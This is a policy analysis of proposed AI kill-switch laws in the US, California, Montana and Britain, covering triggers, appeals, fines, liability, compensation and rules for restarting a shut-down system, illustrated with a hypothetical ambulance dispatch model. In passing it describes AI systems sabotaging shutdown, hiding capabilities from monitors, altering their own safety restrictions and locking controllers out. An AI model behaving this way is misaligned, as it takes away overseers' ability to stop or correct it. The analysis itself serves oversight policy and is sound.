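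The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also run the system, or something built on it, and offer it to others over a network. The company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. In practice, this limits the bill to the largest suppliers' hosted models. The ambulance region would never receive an order, because it earns nothing from its dispatch system, but its supplier might. If the region had built the system on a cheap model, the bill wouldn't apply, even if many lives depended on it. The bill also doesn't seem to cover a supplier that only publishes its model's weights.

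The revenue test may miss new models too. Claude Fable 5 was three days old when the government forced it offline, and it had earned nothing the year before. It is unclear from the bill's text whether a new version counts as the same technology as its predecessors, and therefore whether the bill would have covered Fable 5. The Secretary must update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so a later rule could close this gap. It could also extend the power to much smaller companies, although the Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses.

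### What would trigger an order

The Secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill recognizes four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
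- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission

The ambulance region knows of four deaths from the false bed list, six short of the ten needed for the second trigger. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one death every two days, the tenth would come 12 days later. If forty regions used the same model and lost patients at the same rate, together they would reach ten deaths in half a day, but someone would have to notice that the deaths had a common cause. The supplier has 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and the bill doesn't require it to warn the other regions in the meantime.

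The fault might also count as a loss of control, since the bill's examples include a system that disobeys instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting. To count, though, the system must be pursuing an unintended goal, and the region's engineers don't know whether it has one or is just making mistakes, so lawyers could dispute the question for weeks.

Because an incident must have occurred, imminent danger alone may not be enough. Suppose engineers find strong evidence that the dispatch system will start corrupting drug doses tomorrow, but it has hidden nothing, disobeyed nobody and killed fewer than ten people. The Secretary would probably have to wait, even though a 0.38% chance of that catastrophe was enough to justify a shutdown in the earlier calculation. However, three of the four triggers require no deaths or damage, so a system caught deceiving its monitors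 would meet the incident requirement even if it had not yet caused harm.

The bill does use forward-looking wording elsewhere. When CISA writes rules on what companies must be technically able to do, it must consider graduated measures for cases with "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Those words don't appear in the clause that lets the Secretary give orders. Supporters describe the power in different ways. The title of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, whereas Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes a shutdown after a serious incident has occurred, which is closer to the bill's text.

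The bill might not have applied to either of the events its sponsors cite most. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes tests and covers only systems offered to others, while the Hugging Face break-in began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's computers. The June order was based on a jailbreak, which isn't a covered incident unless something worse follows.

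### From the order to the appeal

Before acting, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither can veto an order. The Secretary can then order the company to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or uses, or shut the system down. The action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

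As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, which would help investigators find the fault, and confirm to the Secretary that it has obeyed. It must also tell every operator and user, as soon and as far as practicable, about the order and how much it might affect them. There is no minimum notice, so the ambulance region might receive the message just as the system shut down. The supplier also knows too little about the region's staffing to judge the effects well.

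A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and a request not answered in that time is treated as refused. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill gives neither option to customers who lose the system, such as an ambulance service that used it for dispatch.

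The Act would allow fines, after notice and a hearing, of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking its other rules. For a company that only just qualifies, $20 million is about 15 times its average daily revenue from the system. A company that earned $50 billion a year from a model would take in about $137 million a day, and could afford to pay the fine and keep defying the order. The Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and a court order would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

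The bill may have a loophole for switches that don't work. It excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this provision would let a supplier whose switch failed when a shutdown was ordered avoid any penalty by repairing it within that period. The drafters presumably had smaller problems in mind, but the bill doesn't expressly require anyone to test a switch beforehand, and it requires an audit only after a company reports that it has carried out an order. FirstEnergy's ten-minute deadline after the 2003 blackout was much firmer.

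### Where disruption counts, and where it doesn't

When CISA writes the capability rules, the bill requires it to consider the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". CISA must also consider requiring measures milder than a shutdown, such as throttling, disabling one function, or moving a dependent operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement of the bill lists throttling as something developers would have to be able to do, but the bill itself only requires CISA to consider mandating it, so a final rule could leave it out.

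The clause on orders requires the Secretary to match the action to the incident, but doesn't mention the disruption or harm the action would cause. Unlike the earlier formula, it would let a Secretary treat a shutdown that kills 200 people the same as one that kills 400. A court might read "proportionate" more broadly, and a sensible Secretary would ask about hospitals anyway. But as far as the public record shows, hospitals were not part of the discussion when officials withdrew Claude in June, so relying on good sense alone seems unwise. Adding critical infrastructure to the clause would take about a dozen words.

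Even then, the Secretary might have little information to weigh. The bill binds suppliers but doesn't require hospitals or ambulance services to record which models they depend on or to keep a fallback. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised a similar concern about continuity for businesses within days of the bill's introduction.

### Bills that leave the switch with a company

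Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to build in a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay.

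The objection blocked only the faster procedure, so the Senate could still take up the bill through its ordinary procedure until this Congress ends in early January. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, nevertheless reports the objection as the end of the bill. A week later, Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same title, according to Targeted News Service.

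As an example of overreach, Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. But this is one of the systems a hospital most needs to be able to stop when it is faulty. A more serious problem with the example is that a switch doesn't give the hospital another way to check prescriptions on the evening it shuts the software down.

Kennedy's approach makes political misuse less likely because no official can order a shutdown. But it adds little for hosted models, which suppliers can already switch off. If a supplier kept a dangerous system running because it was so profitable, the law would ensure that a switch existed but would not give anyone else the right to use it.

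California's legislature had passed a similar requirement two years earlier. SB 1047 would have required the developers of the largest models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and to state in a safety plan when they would do so. In a full shutdown, a developer would have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The federal bill's clause on orders lacks this duty, but SB 1047 placed it on a company that might not know which infrastructure used its model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their cost and size and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. The same objection applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which also sets its threshold at $100 million of computing.

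Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 instead puts the duty on operators. Those who use an AI system to control critical infrastructure must have a reasonable risk management policy based on a recognized framework, such as the one published by NIST, the federal standards agency. The original bill also required a way to return control to people, but the final version seems to have dropped this. The law gives no official a shutdown power, and it makes one harder to create because the state may restrict private computing only for a compelling reason and by narrowly tailored means. But operators are the ones who can train dispatchers and keep paper lists, so the law regulates the right party for reducing the harm of removing a system, even if it requires rather little of them.

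### California and Britain in 2026

Newsom returned to the subject on September 18, 2026, with Executive Order N-9-26, which asked for recommendations on independent oversight of AI companies and on a kill switch. Five days later, he named four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Rob Reich of Stanford. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) lists two proposals then under consideration: placing independent inspectors inside AI companies to check their safety claims, and requiring an emergency shutoff for the most advanced models. Jason Goldman, another of the advisers, said one of the hardest questions was whether a model can be reliably shut down.

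Newsom published the recommendations on November 18, according to LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). They don't bind AI companies, and the legislature would normally have to pass a law before anyone was required to build a switch or had the legal power to order its use. The headline presents the switch as a way to halt dangerous releases. Stopping a release would be much safer than withdrawing a system people already rely on.

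Federal law could limit what California does next. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast. That might have blocked California's inspectors but not necessarily its shutdown power. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, outlined a version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum, but has asked companies whether they would rather deal with the federal government or with fifty states. There is a good reason to give a shutdown power to a single authority, because a California order might disable a model that also runs ambulances in Nevada, whose residents did not elect the officials who issued the order.

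In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI. It would have let the Secretary of State shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. TechRound, relying on a report in Computer Weekly, says the power would have applied when there was a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. Unlike the American bill, the amendment covered harm that hadn't happened yet. Data centre operators would have received notice where possible and could have challenged the decision in the High Court. They would also have had to maintain the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, take part in emergency exercises, and put monitoring and other precautions in place before restarting.

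The exercises are probably the most useful part, provided they include the hospitals as well as the data centres. The trigger covers harm that an AI system might do to essential services, but it doesn't seem to account for the harm that a shutdown could do to them.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch by mid-September. The remark in the title refers to systems created in the United States, which a British switch might not reach. This is a fair objection for a model running on foreign computers, but a weak one for a faulty system in a British data centre, which the Secretary of State could stop. Andrea Miotti, head of Control AI, argued that a country that can't "pull the plug" in such an emergency isn't truly sovereign over AI. In practice, sovereignty would also require British services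 to be able to cope when an American company or official stops a model.

| Proposal | Authorizer | Trigger | Removal cost | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two officials | A covered incident "has occurred" | CISA considers it when writing rules; the clause on orders omits it | Secretary, then D.C. Circuit; the order stays in force during the Secretary's review | In committee at last report, in late November |
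| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy in the Senate, Kean in the House) | The company | System becomes uncontrollable | Left to the company | No government order to review | Not passed; Paul blocked the Senate shortcut |
| SB 1047 (California) | The developer | Conditions in its own safety plan | Developer must consider disruption to critical infrastructure | Attorney general could sue over violations | Vetoed in 2024 |
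| Right to Compute Act (Montana) | The operator | Left to its own risk policy | Left to its own risk policy | No government order to review | Law since 2025 |
| Executive Order N-9-26 (California) | Not settled in law | "Rogue" frontier models | Not settled in law | Not settled in law | Recommendations published; no binding duty yet |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Secretary of State | "Catastrophic risk" | No specific duty reported | High Court | Rejected by the government |

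Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats, who will hold the majority in January, have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### The case for a new law

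Lieu's best argument, made in an opinion article, is that with the June order Washington had to improvise using "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", without risk thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure," Lieu adds. This seems right, for the ambulance region as much as for the White House. A written procedure also lets a supplier prepare and gives a court something to check.

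The bill, however, adds a power without limiting the government's use of export controls. If officials feared a model that had caused no covered incident, they could still send the kind of letter they sent to Anthropic, with no appeal to the D.C. Circuit under the new law and no report to Congress. To ensure the orderly procedure Lieu describes, Congress would also have to make the bill's procedure the only way to order a shutdown, at least inside the United States.

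Supporters also argue that AI systems increasingly act on their own and may resist being stopped. Congressman Ted Lieu says in *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions. His *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from August, says the bill is urgent because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission. Requiring developers to keep a working switch makes sense for such systems even if the government never uses it, because a developer racing its rivals may not spend much on a device that earns nothing.

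Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. But drivers know their brakes work because they use them every day, and a switch that nobody has tried offers much less reassurance.

### Objections to a shutdown power, and replies

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity. Such concern could push lawmakers to pass a law before settling these details.

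The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who decides on a shutdown, but less clear about what an order would stop, which could be one account, one model or everything built on that model. It is least clear about what would trigger an order. For example, a model might "conceal an intention" by plotting against its developers or by leaving a step out of its written reasoning, and the text doesn't distinguish between the two. CISA couldn't easily fix this, because its yearly updates cover the definitions of companies and systems, not of incidents.

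Defenders of the bill can reply that a precise list of triggers would miss AI failures that nobody foresaw. That is a good reason to allow broad triggers for mild, reversible steps, but a much weaker reason to allow them for a full shutdown. The bill uses the same triggers for suspending one account and for shutting down a whole model, and relies on proportionality to separate the two. Requiring a stricter finding before a full shutdown, such as evidence that milder measures had failed or would be too slow, would meet much of the objection without delaying the first response.

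The power could also be misused for political ends. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Homeland Security and both officials whom the Secretary must consult at will. In the Pentagon dispute, one of two courts found that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its speech. An administration that wanted to hurt a supplier could call an odd output a concealed intention, shut down the supplier's main product, and leave the supplier's request for reconsideration unanswered while customers moved to a rival.

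The government can already do something similar with export controls, and the bill at least requires a stated incident and a report to Congress, and allows a challenge in court. These are improvements, but they don't fully answer the concern while the government can still use export controls instead. Congress could let the Secretary act alone for a few days and then require the consent of officials outside the president's direct control, as it does for large failing banks.

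The switch might itself be dangerous, too. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*, by a group of lawyers and technologists, describes a hypothetical AI that has disabled air traffic control, is attacking the power grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. The article argues that a mandatory switch wouldn't solve this problem and would create new risks for critical infrastructure. It recommends rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

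A system that has locked out its controllers could presumably defeat a switch that relies on the same passwords. The bill should require the switch to be independent of the system it stops, but it doesn't. A lockout is the last stage of a failure, though, and people would have had a better chance of stopping the system when it first hid something from its monitors, which is one of the bill's triggers. Nik Kairinos, the head of the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, told TechRound in a comment on the British amendment that if a system has to be switched off entirely, people have already missed the warning signs.

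One new risk is that a hostile state or criminal could steal the switch or forge an order to use it. Suppose forty ambulance regions depend on one model, and an immediate shutdown would kill 200 people in each, or 8,000 in all. Suppose also that each year there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 50,000 people unless someone used the switch. Using it then would save a net 42,000 lives, so having the switch would save an average of 210 lives a year. If attackers had more than a 2.6% chance each year of triggering an equally long shutdown, the switch would cause more deaths than it prevented.

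The best reply is that a malicious shutdown could be reversed quickly. If the supplier recognized the fraud and restored service within an hour, and one person died in each region, an attack would kill 40 people instead of 8,000. The switch would then be worth having even if attackers succeeded every year. Suppliers of hosted models also already have such a switch, so the bill would give attackers little more to steal. The bill leaves the controls with the company and gives the government only the right to issue orders. A government-held button connected to every supplier would be a much more attractive target.

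Forged orders would still be a danger, particularly at night and when disobedience carries fines of $20 million a day. The bill doesn't set out how a supplier should check that an order is genuine. The US procedure for shutting down mobile networks includes such a check. CISA could write a similar one before the first emergency, with a number for suppliers to call back and a named official who answers it.

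## Court review, liability, compensation and restarting

A law can give the head of the health authority the power to switch off the dispatch system, but she may still hesitate if she expects the callers' families to sue her. Lawyers have long illustrated this kind of hesitation with a story that the Lord Mayor let the Great Fire of London spread in 1666 because he was afraid of having to pay for any houses he pulled down.

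### What the Lord Mayor was afraid of

A footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952) quotes the version of the story that judges know, which comes from a 1788 Pennsylvania case. In it, the mayor refused to have forty wooden houses pulled down, or to let anyone remove the furniture of some absent lawyers, "for fear he should be answerable for a trespass", and half the city burned as a result.

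The Pennsylvania judges cited the Earl of Clarendon, the king's chief minister during the fire. Wilkinson's *Londina Illustrata* reprints Clarendon's account, which differs from theirs. In it, the mayor, Sir Thomas Bludworth, answered that he "durst not do it without the consent of the owners". Clarendon doesn't mention forty houses or payment. The lawyers appear in a separate anecdote, in which some gentlemen of the Inner Temple wouldn't rescue their absent colleagues' goods because it was illegal to break into a man's rooms. The judges seem to have merged the two stories.

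Bludworth may still have been thinking of a lawsuit when he spoke of consent. But Clarendon also describes him as inexperienced and as terrified as everybody else. He may not have taken the fire seriously at first, since the University of Oxford's *Facing up to catastrophe* reports him saying that "a woman could piss it out". Later that Sunday, Pepys brought him the king's command to spare no houses. Bludworth replied, according to Pepys's diary entry *Sunday 2 September 1666*, that he had been pulling houses down, but people wouldn't obey him and the fire was moving too fast. Doubts about his legal authority, panic and bad judgment probably all caused some delay in the first few hours. There is no good evidence that a promise to cover his costs would have saved London.

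### Why owners often receive nothing

American courts dealt with the same problem after a fire in San Francisco on December 24, 1849. John Geary, the city's chief magistrate, had a house and store blown up with gunpowder to stop the flames. The owners were still carrying out their goods and could have saved more. They sued Geary personally and won $7,500, but the Supreme Court of California ruled against them on appeal in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853).

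The court applied a rule now called *public necessity*. Someone who destroys another person's building to stop a fire from spreading doesn't have to pay for it if they act in good faith and under apparent necessity. The necessity "must be clearly shown", and a person who acts without it is liable as a trespasser. The court let the person on the spot decide whether the destruction is necessary, because an owner who hopes to save his property is a poor judge of that. It admitted that irresponsible people might destroy houses needlessly under this rule, and hoped the legislature would set a procedure and a way to compensate owners.

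The judges denied compensation partly because the house would have burned within minutes anyway. That reason didn't apply to the goods, which the owners could have saved. For the goods, the judges reasoned that if officials were liable, they would too often wait for people to remove them, and by then blowing up the house would be useless. The judges also held that the constitutional duty to pay for property taken "for public use" didn't apply, because the state wasn't taking the house to use it.

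The first reason isn't essential, at least when the owner sues the city. *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco*, a California Supreme Court case, concerned another building blown up in the same fire. Referees had found that the fire would not inevitably have destroyed it, but the city still owed nothing, as the court confirmed a year later in *Correas v. City of San Francisco*. In Massachusetts, payment could depend on how many officials gave the order. A decision in Federal Cases, a series of old law reports, describes a rule under which a town paid for a demolished building if three fire-wards had ordered it, but not if one had. Owners were therefore least likely to be paid when the decision was most rushed.

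The Caltex case extended the principle to war. In December 1941, the US Army destroyed oil terminals in Manila as Japanese troops entered the city. The government paid the oil companies for the fuel and vehicles it had used or destroyed, but not for the terminals. The US Supreme Court upheld this because the Army had destroyed the terminals only to keep them from the enemy and hadn't taken them for its own use. Two judges dissented because they thought that when the government sacrifices one person's property for the common good, "the public purse" should bear the loss.

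A supplier whose faulty model the government switched off would probably struggle to get compensation under these cases, because the model itself would be the source of the danger, like a house on fire. The supplier might have a stronger claim if officials took over its computers to run a replacement dispatch service, since that would be closer to using the property than destroying it. The comparison is loose because a shutdown order usually leaves the model intact but stops its owner from running it, which neither case involved.

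### When the loss is a life

The judges in these cases said very little about an official who saves many lives by sacrificing a few. In the Caltex case, they spoke of destroying the property of a few to save the property of many and "the lives of many more". The California judges quoted a passage that bases the rule on the same principle that lets someone in a shipwreck keep a plank "though the life of another be sacrificed". But they were deciding who pays for a house, and English judges later convicted two shipwrecked sailors who killed to survive.

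The reasons for denying payment are also weaker for deaths. A house in the path of a fire is already nearly worthless, whereas most of the callers who die after a switch-off would have lived if the system had stayed on, and they did not cause the danger. The dissenters' principle seems much fairer here. If the region switches off its system to protect patients across the country, the country should compensate the families.

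Compensation needn't be expensive if the whole country pays for it. If the immediate shutdown kills 200 people and each family receives $1 million, the total is $200 million, or a little over $3 for each of the country's 60 million people. If the region alone had to pay, the cost would be $100 for each of its two million residents, and the health authority would have a financial reason to leave the system on and expose everyone else to the risk.

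The hard part is working out whom to pay. Statisticians might estimate that 200 more people died than usual, but they couldn't identify which deaths the shutdown caused, because some stroke patients who waited longer would have died anyway. A fund could pay every family whose relative died after a delay of, say, more than ten minutes. Some families would receive money for deaths that the shutdown didn't cause, but most would avoid years of argument about whether a faster ambulance could have saved their relative.

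### Immunity, and the motive to prepare

Families who receive compensation from a fund can still sue the official. Governments can block these lawsuits by granting *immunity*, which protects the official even if they made a mistake. The investigators of the 2003 blackout wanted immunity for operators who cut power under approved guidelines.

Texas has a broader form of immunity. In *CPS Energy v. Electric Reliability Council of Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court of Texas gave immunity to ERCOT, the nonprofit corporation that runs most of the state's grid. San Antonio's utility had sued over electricity prices during the 2021 winter storm, and a group of investors had sued over forecasts from years earlier that they said were misleading. The ruling will probably also free ERCOT from suits by thousands of Texans over deaths, injuries and damage from the storm's power cuts, according to The Texas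 Tribune's *ERCOT can't be sued over power grid failures during 2021 winter storm* (2023).

The majority, in a 5–4 vote, granted ERCOT immunity because the state controls its budget, rules and board. It didn't consider whether ERCOT had acted in good faith, so a careless decision gets the same protection as a careful one. The dissenters would have made immunity depend on whether the state had actually controlled the conduct. The majority answered that ERCOT is still accountable to the state. Its regulator can fine or replace it, and after the storm the legislature overhauled its board and required power companies to prepare for cold weather. The judges also pointed out that ERCOT would have to raise its fees to cover damages, so electricity customers would pay for them.

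The best argument for immunity is that it removes a motive to delay. How much it helps depends on what officials risk by waiting. If families can sue over a shutdown but not over a failure to shut down, an official has a reason to wait even when waiting will probably kill more people. Officials who delay seem hard to sue in Texas. In June 2026, the state's supreme court let stand the dismissal of a negligence suit over the slow police response to the 2022 Uvalde school shooting, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas Supreme Court rejects lawsuit by survivors of Uvalde school shooting* (2026). Where officials can't be sued for delay, immunity for shutdowns gives them the same protection whether they act or wait.

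The argument against immunity is that it also removes a motive to prepare. In the earlier example, 190 of the 200 deaths from an immediate switch-off happen because no fallback is ready. If nobody can sue the region over those 190 deaths, it has less reason to keep paying dispatchers who are rarely busy.

It would be better to penalize a region for having no fallback whether or not a shutdown ever happens than to let families sue it after one. Even if the official who decides to switch the system off were protected, lawsuits would give the least prepared region the most to lose by switching off, because nobody can sue over a missing fallback until a shutdown reveals that it is missing. An inspector could instead visit once a year, ask the control room to run a busy hour by hand, and fine the region if it can't. The health authority could then receive full immunity for the decision to switch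 off without anyone losing the motive to prepare.

### A judge before the order or after it

Immunity from damages doesn't have to mean that no court ever examines the order. A judge could approve it beforehand, or review it later.

Requiring a judge's prior approval delays a shutdown. At a 3% risk of catastrophe over 60 days, each day of waiting adds about 25 expected deaths, or about 6 if the duty manager has already restricted the system. A mistaken shutdown needlessly causes 190 deaths. A one-day wait is therefore worthwhile only if there is more than about a 13% chance that the judge will stop a mistaken order, or about 3% with the restriction in place.

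A judge probably wouldn't catch many honest errors. At night she would probably hear only from the government, and would read the same logs that had misled the engineers. She might also refuse a justified order because a 3% risk sounds too small, and that refusal would lead to about 1,300 deaths on average. She would be more useful against abuse. An official who wants to punish a supplier has to give the judge a reason other than the real one, and she can ask why a milder step wouldn't do.

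Court review after a shutdown doesn't delay it, but can take years. The San Francisco owners waited more than three years for a final answer, and the oil companies nearly eleven. Davidson (2026) reports in *Court tosses investment firm's Winter Storm Uri claims* that a Texas appeals court was still deciding claims from the February 2021 storm in December 2026. The June order against Anthropic ended before any judge had ruled on it. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the supplier of a system appeal, but not the ambulance service that uses it.

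Even a very fast court could be too late for many callers. Suppose that 80 of the 200 deaths happen in the first three days, while the dispatchers are still adjusting, and the other 120 over the next 60 days. If the authority switches the system off on Friday evening and a judge overturns the order on Monday evening, the ruling comes too late to save those 80 people. Late review can still lead to compensation for their families and make officials more careful next time. For that, the court needs a written record of what the official knew when she decided, and must be willing to hear the case after the order has ended. American courts sometimes hear such cases if the dispute is likely to recur and would always end too soon for review.

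The Dodd-Frank Act combines prior court review with a time limit. If the directors of a failing financial company don't consent to receivership, the Treasury Secretary must ask a federal court for approval. If the judge hasn't decided within 24 hours, the request succeeds automatically. A similar rule could work for an AI system that the operator has already restricted, but probably not for one that could corrupt drug doses within the hour.

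### Who may restart the system

Officials tend to plan the start of an emergency measure more carefully than its end. During the 2021 storm, the Texas regulator told ERCOT to set the wholesale price of electricity at its maximum, $9,000 per megawatt-hour. ERCOT ended the power cuts on February 17 but kept the price at the maximum for another 32 hours. San Antonio's utility says this led to $16 billion in overcharges. The Supreme Court of Texas didn't decide whether keeping the price that high was a mistake, which depends partly on how much power was available in those hours. If the order had expired at a fixed time, officials would at least have had to consider whether to extend it.

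No single party should decide alone whether to restart the dispatch system. The supplier is losing money while the system is off, and the ambulance service is exhausted and wants it back. The official who ordered the shutdown may be biased towards keeping it off, because restarting early can look like admitting an error. Everyone would also blame her for a catastrophe after a restart, while few would notice the extra deaths from slow ambulances. Her immunity should therefore cover the restart as well as the shutdown. A sensible rule would require her consent, a technical finding from an engineer who doesn't work for the supplier, and confirmation from the ambulance service that its staff are ready to change over again.

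The engineer can gather some evidence while the system is off. An isolated copy could receive the same calls as the dispatchers without being able to send ambulances or change any records. At 100 calls an hour, it would handle 7,200 in three days. If staff checked every choice against the wards and found no errors, the true error rate would probably be below about 1 in 2,400. That would be good evidence that the bed list works again, but almost none about a rare fault that corrupts drug doses. Engineers would need to find the cause of that fault and reproduce it on invented records.

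### An order that expires after 72 hours

Some existing emergency powers lapse unless someone renews them, after 15 days for US grid security orders and up to 30 for British emergency regulations. Those periods are too long for ambulance dispatch. At two deaths a day, 30 people would die in 15 days before anyone had to reconsider. An order could instead expire after 72 hours:

| Time | What happens |
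|---|---|
| Friday, 6 p.m. | The head of the health authority orders the shutdown and records the trigger and her 3% estimate of the risk. Engineers copy the system's memory. |
| Saturday, 6 p.m. | A judge receives the record and may end the order. Hospitals report how long patients are waiting. |
| Sunday, 6 p.m. | The independent engineer gives a new estimate of the risk. |
| Monday, 6 a.m. | The ambulance service and the supplier comment on whether to renew. |
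| Monday, 6 p.m. | The order lapses unless a second official renews it for another 72 hours. |

By Monday evening, the 80 deaths of the first three days have already happened, so they can't affect the choice. Keeping the system off until a replacement is ready in 60 days would lead to another 120 deaths. Suppose the engineers have repaired the bed list. With the earlier figures, a full restart followed by an orderly removal would lead to 10 deaths and carry the risk of catastrophe. A restart without access to hospital records, with nurses assigning the beds, would lead to 50 deaths and carry a fifth of that risk.

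| Chance of catastrophe in the next 60 days | Full restart | Restricted restart | Stay off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 35 | 55 | 120 |
| 0.4% | 210 | 90 | 120 |
| 1% | 510 | 150 | 120 |
| 3% | 1,510 | 350 | 120 |

A full restart is best if the risk is below 0.1%, a restricted restart if it is between 0.1% and 0.7%, and staying off if it is higher. On Friday, restricting the system was better than switching it off at any risk up to 1.5%. So if the risk is 1%, the authority should restrict a system that is running but leave a stopped one off, because the worst of the harm from switching it off has already happened. An official who refuses to restart at a risk she would have tolerated on Friday isn't necessarily being inconsistent.

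The system shouldn't come back on automatically when the order lapses, because the second official might have been ill or forgotten to renew it. If the risk were still 3%, a full restart by default would lead to about 1,390 more deaths than renewal, and a restricted restart to about 230 more. A restricted restart is the safer default, and the ambulance service should still have to confirm that it is ready. A supplier might also hold back its logs until the order ran out, so the deadline should be extended if the supplier hasn't handed them over.

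Renewal can become routine, as it has with American sanctions emergencies. Each renewal should therefore require a new estimate of the risk and a count of the deaths so far. From the second one on, renewals could also require a judge's approval in advance. The system is off by then, so the judge can spend a day hearing from the supplier and the hospitals without exposing anyone to the fault.
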